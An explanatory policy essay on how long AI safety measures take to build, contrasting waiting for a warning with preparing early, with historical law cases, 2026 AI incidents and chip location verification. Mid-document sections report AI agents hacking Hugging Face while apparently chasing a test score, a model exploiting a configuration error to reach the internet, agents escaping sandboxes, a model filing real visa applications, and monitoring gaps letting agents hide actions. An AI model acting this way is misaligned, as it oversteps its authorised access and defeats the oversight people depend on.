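# How long AI safety measures take to build, and what it costs to start only after a warning

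## What a lead time is and why it matters for waiting

AI safety measures are the tools, laws, institutions and research that governments and companies use, or could use, to prevent severe harm from AI systems. Such harm includes attacks on banks and power grids, biological weapons made with an AI system's help, and AI systems that escape human control. Some measures already work, but many are still proposals, such as dependable ways to track AI chips or confirm that a rival has stopped training a model. Building these measures costs money and may slow a profitable industry, so a recurring idea in AI policy is to wait until an alarming event shows that they are worth building. This assumes that people can still build what they need after the event and before the danger arrives.

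### Lead times, warnings and lags

The *lead time* of a measure is the time from the decision to build it until it works well enough to rely on. It continues after a legislature passes an AI law if there are no inspectors to enforce it. A chip company can likewise announce a security feature long before the lead time ends, because somebody still has to check that a determined owner cannot switch the feature off.

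A *warning*, which people in the field often call a "warning shot", is an AI incident or finding alarming enough to change what governments or companies are willing to do. An event can have that effect without killing anyone. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. A resignation can also be a warning. Semafor reported that a departing Anthropic researcher's account of what AI developers privately fear had shaken some members of Congress.

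Disasters, however, sometimes change very little. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses Covid. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mere possibility should have been enough to end experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious, yet in August 2025 such work continued around the world with few restrictions. Covid was a catastrophe, but it hardly counts as a warning about laboratories under the definition used here.

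The *warning interval* is the time between a warning and the danger it warns of. Nobody can measure it when the warning comes, because the danger has not yet arrived, so anyone planning around it has to guess its length. That guess depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, an interval that seems long enough at today's pace could shrink while people are relying on it.

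The *decision lag* is the time between a warning and a binding decision to act on it. It covers working out what happened, agreeing that AI had a part in it, debating the response, and passing binding rules. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, similarly separates reporting latency from institutional response time. The early part of the lag can be long. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht points out that after an AI-assisted cyberattack, people would face blackouts and extortion demands first and ask about the attackers' tools much later. By then, politicians may have responded with tougher cybersecurity rules and left AI alone.

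How long the building takes after that depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. Suppose dinner is soup and fresh bread. The soup takes an hour. For the bread, mixing the dough takes 15 minutes, the rise two hours, baking 40 minutes and cooling 20. These steps must follow one another, so the bread takes three and a quarter hours of *serial time*, which more people or money cannot shorten. A second cook can make the soup, but dinner will be ready no sooner, because the bread is the longest chain of dependent steps in the meal. Project planners call that chain the *critical path*, and it sets the shortest possible duration of a project. If guests call at five to say they will arrive at seven, it is too late to start the bread, but dough that has been rising since three will be baked and cooled by six.

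### The timing condition

The guests' phone call is a warning, and the same arithmetic applies to AI policy. A measure that people put off until a warning will be ready in time only if

*warning interval ≥ decision lag + remaining lead time*

The *remaining* lead time is the time needed to finish whatever work is left when the decision comes. If nobody has started, it is the full lead time. When measures depend on one another, as a treaty depends on a way to verify compliance, the lead time that matters is the critical path, the longest chain of dependent work across all the measures.

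Faster AI progress is likely to shorten the left side of this condition more than the right. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. In largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, attack and defence might keep pace with each other. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research and the work of government, which would shorten the right side by an unknown amount.

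Meeting the condition is also not enough, because a response can be on time and still be wrong. Leicht's example is the Maginot Line. France took the German threat of the 1930s seriously and finished its border fortifications in time, in 1938, but in 1940 German motorised forces went around them through the Ardennes.

### The case for waiting

The case for waiting is stronger than its critics tend to allow, because knowledge about AI risk is thin but improving, and governments that write rules later can draw on more of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work. The report gives equal weight to the risk that waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Still, early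 rules can miss their target. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so a rule from a few years ago that looked only at the size of the initial training run would now miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

If strict AI rules cannot pass today, an advocate might also reasonably save the effort until they can. Global regulation of potentially dangerous technologies has usually followed a catastrophe. Axios' *Don't hold your breath for global AI rules* (2023) claimed that it always had, but states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, largely before their use. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that many researchers expect costly restrictions on AI to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Hinton expects much the same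 and compares a serious AI incident to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*. Even when the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation in September 2026, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found neither President Trump nor Congress in a hurry to provide it.

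The point about evidence is the weakest of these, because evidence about AI does not accumulate automatically. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which patched Bing Chat after it began threatening users in 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes that evidence harder to get, so the first rules should aim to gather information. Anyone who wants to wait for better evidence therefore has a reason to want those rules early. Delay also has another drawback. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of the internet to argue that early design choices and security protocols shape the problems regulators face long afterwards.

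### Three positions

The people closest to a "wait for a warning" position want firm evidence before they commit to rules, though hardly anyone openly says that governments should do nothing until there is a disaster. Casper and colleagues collect examples, most of them from 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing regulatory regime until people understood what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean little, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Their critics put these people in one group, and a laboratory finding might satisfy some of them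 as well as a disaster would. Still, if lead times start only when the evidence comes in, the position depends completely on the timing condition.

Waiting can be sensible for some harms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that economic adjustment policy respond to observed economic effects, because it explicitly assumes that disruption will unfold over years, though it recommends having protection for displaced workers in place beforehand. For security, however, it recommends that governments plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building evaluation facilities too soon.

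A second group would *prepare now and act on a warning*. This group wants to begin the slow work immediately and hold the costly restrictions in reserve, spending now to keep a choice open for later (economists call the benefit option value). Chan and colleagues say that preparations must come first, so that governments can activate them as evidence about benefits and risks emerges. Their list includes standard reports from AI companies on how far AI is automating AI development, tools to verify future agreements, and emergency plans. The Institute for Law & AI quotes its own Mackenzie Arnold as wanting government response capabilities "in place before the next major incident". Leicht, who is skeptical of wake-up calls, would also invest in the ability to show quickly that AI caused a given harm, since political attention peaks when the harm happens and may be gone by the time investigators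 explain it.

Companies are preparing too, with their own interests in mind. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a large cyberattack. Many industry insiders told her that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. The executives think regulation has no chance at present and want to shape the laws Washington would turn to afterwards, so they spend much of their effort educating members of Congress. OpenAI said that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Drafts prepared in advance shorten the decision lag after an event, but they favour whoever wrote them.

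The third position is to *act fully now*. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, and they strongly advise against counting on a warning. They think an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a second chance, so any warning would come from a much weaker system. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI for pandemic defence, and needed it sooner. Some politicians have proposed similar policies. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Elizabeth Warren for a pause in advanced AI development.

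Milder versions of the same impatience are common. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told Roll Call in 2024 that if regulators wait for concrete harms, regulation will almost certainly come too late. Semafor reported that Senator Amy Klobuchar said "we need to act now and not wait" about a bill for what she called commonsense guardrails, which are much less restrictive than a halt.

The difference between preparing and acting fully now is the decision lag. Preparation can in principle reduce the remaining lead time to zero, but somebody must still decide to act, so even a perfectly prepared government needs a warning interval at least as long as its decision lag. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there will be such an interval, but they still want people to prepare in case a smaller disaster creates an opportunity to act. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once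 an intelligence explosion begins, but they still think it worthwhile to build measures and hold them ready.

### Quick measures and slow ones

Lead times would matter less if every measure were quick, but only some are. A company can pause its own training run as soon as its managers decide to, and *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports OpenAI's second such pause since July. Governments can also act quickly when the necessary law already exists. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). The law was already in place, so most of the lead time had passed years earlier.

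Quick measures tend to be fragile, though. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a public letter in July 2026 acknowledged that no single laboratory was in a position to slow down alone, Axios reported. A pause that rivals join and can trust needs ways to confirm that competitors have really stopped, agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, and a body with the standing to call it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out in June 2026 that none of these existed. So "pause" can mean one laboratory stopping, which has almost no lead time, or a coordinated stop, which has a long one, and an argument for waiting that is based on the first has little bearing on the second. The two can work together, since a pause that holds back the danger lengthens the warning interval and gives the slower measures more time.

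Most proposals for checking such a pause rely on *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, so it is easier to govern than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and leave little trace. Advanced chips are physical goods made by a handful of manufacturers, and the data centres that hold thousands of them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips, legislators can set thresholds based on them, and governments can block their export. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and a rule about large data centres would not recall the many open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, that anyone can already download.

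New chip hardware is the clearest case of a long lead time. An *on-chip mechanism* is a security feature inside an AI chip that can report or limit how its owner uses it. Engineers have to design the feature, and testers have to try to break it. The manufacturer then has to fit it into a future generation of chips, produce them and ship them. Nearly all of these steps have to happen one after another, and older chips without the feature keep running until their owners retire them. Chan and colleagues explain that AI might accelerate itself through software first because developers can use a software improvement almost immediately, while hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Treaties and regulatory agencies are also slow, but because of ratification, budgets and recruitment.

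*Alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, is harder to place on this scale. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went beyond the bounds of a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI so that alignment research, among other things, could keep up. Nobody can work out how much time the research would need by listing its steps, as a chip designer could for a chip. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant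 line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. When a model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without learning what caused it. They are among the field's most pessimistic writers, and there is some evidence on the other side. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts had.

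## From warning to decision: how quickly governments and companies act

The decision lag covers five steps. Someone has to notice the event, people have to agree on its cause, and a person or body with the authority to act has to take up the issue. That person or body then has to choose a measure and make it binding. Any step can take the longest, and a government that finishes one in a day may spend years on another.

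### Where the time goes

With AI agents, even noticing a problem can take months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic wanted a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The public learned of them in October. The department processed none of them, so the delay did little harm. Sometimes an outsider notices first. OpenAI says Irregular, a company that tests its models, told it on 29 July 2026 about a security exercise that should have had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the name of the fictional target matched a real domain.

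Agreeing on the cause of harm can take years. The German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957. Doctors saw more and more babies with severe limb defects, but the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz did not trace them to the drug until November 1961, when Grünenthal withdrew it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the US government named suspects within days.

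Finding someone with authority to act is quick when a law already gives an official that power, as export control law does for the US Commerce Secretary, and slow when nobody has the job. Choosing a measure is faster when somebody has already written one down, and two of the fastest major US laws passed after a shock relied on measures written beforehand.

### Two fast laws and the drafts behind them

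Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data until the company that wanted to sell it gave up in March 1962. But the company had given doctors more than two million tablets for what it called trials. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. The Senate voted 78 to 0 for a new drug law on 23 August, the House followed in September, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

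Congress already had a bill to work from when it wrote that law. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced the bill in April 1961. He cared mostly about prices. His bill would have let rivals make patented drugs sooner and made companies prove that their drugs worked. In June 1962 his colleagues on the Senate Judiciary Committee stripped out much of it over his protests. The thalidomide story led Congress to restore the parts about safety and effectiveness, but not the patent provisions.

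The 1962 drug law only partly addressed the problem thalidomide had exposed. Its best-known requirement, which came from Kefauver's draft, was proof that a drug was effective. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was harmful, and the 1938 drug safety law had been enough for Kelsey to keep it off the market. Other parts of the new law responded to thalidomide more directly. Under the old law, an application took effect automatically if the FDA raised no objection in time, but now the FDA had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it. Researchers also generally had to get the consent of people in drug trials. Signing the law ended the decision lag but not the lead time, because the FDA did not publish detailed rules on what counted as a well-controlled trial until 1970.

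The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance and investigation, took 45 days. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001. The Justice Department had its proposals in front of Congress by 19 September, and it could do that because many of them were old:

- One provision let investigators trace phone and internet traffic nationwide with a single court order. Senators Charles Schumer and Jon Kyl had introduced a bill for nationwide tracing orders in 2000.
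- Another let agents search a home and tell the occupants later. The Senate had passed a similar power in a methamphetamine bill in 1999, but it dropped out before that bill became law.
- The Act extended roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, to intelligence cases. The Clinton administration had asked for wider roving wiretaps after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and Congress had left them out of its 1996 terrorism law.
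- Much of the money-laundering part came from a bill that a House committee approved in 2000 and another that Senator Carl Levin introduced in August 2001, weeks before the attacks.

Congress limited some of the new powers. The Justice Department wanted to detain non-citizens suspected of terrorism indefinitely, and Congress allowed seven days without charge. But Congress also saved some time by skipping scrutiny. The House Judiciary Committee had approved its own version of the bill 36 to 0, and on 12 October the House leadership replaced it with a text close to the Senate's, which the House passed the same day. To partly make up for the haste, lawmakers set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. New institutions took longer than new powers, and Congress did not create the Department of Homeland Security until November 2002.

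Having a draft ready shortens the last two steps, choosing a measure and making it binding. It doesn't help people notice a problem or agree on its cause, and the measure can still fail for lack of votes. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, Senator Dianne Feinstein had a ban on assault weapons ready, since an earlier version had been law from 1994 to 2004. Only 40 of 100 senators voted for it. Kefauver-Harris and the PATRIOT Act are famous partly because they passed, so they are weak evidence of how often a waiting draft becomes law. Earlier drafting seems to help international agreements too. States adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, building on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published.

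Another drawback of drafts written in advance is that they usually address an earlier problem. Kefauver wrote his to address drug prices, and some of the PATRIOT Act's powers began as proposals against drug dealers and computer crime. Drafts therefore need updating, which takes little work compared with starting over, but someone has to do it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

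Explaining why the agents did it took longer. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The right remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem was a leaky test environment, better isolation fixes it. If the agents will pursue a score by whatever route is open, isolation only limits the damage, and a fix has to come from alignment research, which is slower.

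By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A government that started designing a response in July would have done so with only a small part of the facts.

### What the pauses covered and how long they held

People who aren't worried about lead times often assume that someone can always shut an AI system down. OpenAI's response is a fair test of this assumption, because the company had strong reasons to act quickly and full control over its own computers.

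According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the incident the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then went through the remaining work item by item. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs after that. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued throughout.

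While this was happening, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It made this public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its preparedness framework required. OpenAI first published that framework in 2023, so by August 2026 it already had a threshold and a rule for what to do when a model might have crossed it, roughly as Congress already had Kefauver's bill. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework itself, and on 18 August it announced that it would revise it. Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI made its conclusion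 public, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found flaws in open-source software that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

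It is harder to say whether 11 days were enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that neither had verified the fixes. Within seven weeks of the restart OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's AI newsletter listed in *AI #195* on 19 November.

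In June, a US government order took two AI models offline within hours. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that no foreign national anywhere could have access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, so an order about foreign nationals also cut off American customers and some of Anthropic's own staff. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes the order to a trusted partner's report of a way around Fable's guardrails. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic called the response disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard across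 the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) lists what Anthropic agreed to in return, including working with the government on protocols for future releases and telling it about malicious activity. The broad order thus got the government some of the more specific arrangements it had lacked.

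Companies and governments can therefore take blunt measures at once. In these cases the measures lasted between 11 days and less than six weeks, and most covered only part of the work. Nobody tried to keep one in place for longer, so these cases don't show whether a pause of a year or more would last. But there is clear pressure to resume. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that the new monitoring alone takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the White House's new AI task force, told CNBC that there is "no magical kill switch", because adversaries would carry on if the United States slowed down, MeriTalk reported. A pause of a few weeks gives engineers time to repair a test environment, but it would barely help anyone who needed to design a new chip.

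### Washington's response

Washington did little publicly in the two months after the break-in. The open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July did not commit anyone to anything.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits, which leaves the industry regulating itself. "Morally binding" was President Trump's phrase. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the plan legal force.

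On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", MeriTalk reported.

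The Force has 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities and report on them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That would make the report due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a separate study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

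The Force's actions so far concern the first step, noticing. Anthropic's visa applications prompted it to tell AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate delay. Hoefer reports that Michael is designing the disclosure process, and that the day after the meeting three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. A working reporting system could shorten the next decision lag by months. Whether a company would face any penalty for ignoring it depends on the authority that Warner asked about.

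The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, does have legal powers. Its investigation became public on 30 September but had begun earlier in the year, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026), *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. The companies must answer or fight the demands, which ask for documents and do not limit training. The demands may not even be a response to the events of July, since the investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas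 OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported.

The Justice Department also set up a task force, through a memorandum dated 13 October that it made public on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell, describes the task force's role as coordinating enforcement of existing law and advising on bills that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

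The table counts from 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

| Response | Date | Days after 20 July | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | on or soon after 20 July | about 0 | No, OpenAI decides when to resume |
| Employees' letter | 28 July | 8 | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | 71 | No |
| Super Intelligence Force announced | 4 October | 76 | No company so far |
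| Justice Department task force | 13 October | 85 | Coordinates existing law, adds no duties for companies |
| FTC demands | 14 October | 86 | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic must respond |
| Voluntary incident practices | 16 October | 88 | No |
| Accord's minimum internal controls due | 31 January 2027 | 195 | No |
| Force's report due | about 12 February 2027 | 207 | No |

In 1962 Congress took 87 days to go from a newspaper story to a signed drug law, whereas in 2026 the FTC was asking for documents on day 86. The comparison slightly favors 1962, because thalidomide had injured thousands of children abroad while the break-in killed nobody, and because Kefauver had already done nearly three years of work.

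### Early December 2026

Administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable that the White House announced. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. These controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House statement reported by CNA mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

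Legislation is less advanced. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that around the same time Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the five things he thinks an AI law should include. Much of the public would probably accept a law like this. CBS News cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Trump, however, rejects broader regulation and has said that the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" can deal with bad conduct.

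Under existing law, the government can punish a company after an incident and, as the June order showed, take a model off the market overnight. But no federal measure since July sets conditions a company must meet before training or testing a dangerous model, the kind of rule most obviously needed after the break-in. The decision lag on such a rule had reached 136 days by 3 December and was still growing.

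## Tracking where AI chips are

So far, governments have tried to track AI chips mostly to catch smugglers. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by sending chips through third countries. An agreement to limit AI training would also require knowing where the chips are, because inspectors cannot check a data centre they don't know about.

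The lead time for chip tracking is also unusually well documented. In 2024 researchers described a workable method, in 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to require location checks, and by early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law.

### Register, location check, inspectors and penalties

A tracking system needs a register of chips and their owners, a way to check that each chip is at its registered location, inspectors to follow up when a check fails, and penalties that deter cheating.

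US export law already applies to a chip after its sale, so the government can fine a foreign reseller or seek the reseller's arrest. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips.

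The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, already has some inspectors. Its budget is small and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald would like private auditors to share the work, but the government has no system for accrediting them.

A register of where AI chips are barely exists. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which record what companies shipped but not where the chips are now. Only foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Between Nvidia and its final owner, a chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and one of many small resellers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" of knowing where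 chips end up after the first export.

A late start also hurts the register most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the basic method as finding the chips at one moment and monitoring them from then on. A register that began in 2028 could list the chips whose owners came forward and any that inspectors found. But the shell companies that smugglers use tend to disappear after a sale, and spending more money later cannot recover records that nobody kept.

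### Timing a chip's reply

*Location verification* is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS is a poor way to do it, because the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. In April 2024 two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended timing the chip's replies to messages instead. Their report, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, concluded that software alone could do this soon and fairly cheaply. The method is called delay-based location verification, and it has four steps:

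1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. A matching public key lets others check the chip's signature but not forge it.
2. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Since the number is different every time, nobody can record an old reply and reuse it.
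4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

*maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2*

Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 150 km between the chip and the server. For example, an export licence might place a batch of chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, near a landmark server in Singapore. If a chip replies in 8 milliseconds, it is within 1,200 km of Singapore. The nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. It could still be in Jakarta, which is within 1,200 km, but replies to servers in other cities would narrow the area down.

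In this example the signal takes well under a millisecond to cover the distance to Johor. Network equipment and the chip's own work account for most of the 8 milliseconds. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) puts the delay from the edge of the network alone at about 5 milliseconds, which adds 750 km to the limit. The extra distance doesn't matter in Johor, but Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so the landmark there would have to be very close to the chips, perhaps in the same building.

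The method can fail in several ways:

- **Slow replies prove little.** A reply that takes 30 milliseconds allows a distance of 4,500 km, which takes in much of China, but a busy network could also explain it. Smugglers can add delay on purpose, so that a clear violation looks like a bad connection.
- **Fast lines can mislead.** Internet traffic travels through glass at about two thirds of the speed of light, and rarely in a straight line. Verifiers can therefore get a tighter estimate by comparing a reply with typical past delays, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. But a smuggler with a fast private line would then seem closer than they are. Using the speed of light as the limit removes this trick, at the price of a larger area.
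- **Someone may steal the key.** Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. With a copy of a chip's key, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Hackers could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.
- **Chips in boxes do not reply.** The check works only after somebody has installed a chip and connected it, and much smuggling happens in transit. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but only in selected ones.

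These weaknesses limit the method but don't make it useless. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the options and preferred a centralised system of timed replies, with physical inspections to investigate leads. The report says such a system should raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings have had too little attention. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, raises the more basic objection that a chip's location doesn't show whom it serves. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct, and finding out what a chip is doing takes other tools, including on-chip mechanisms that measure its use.

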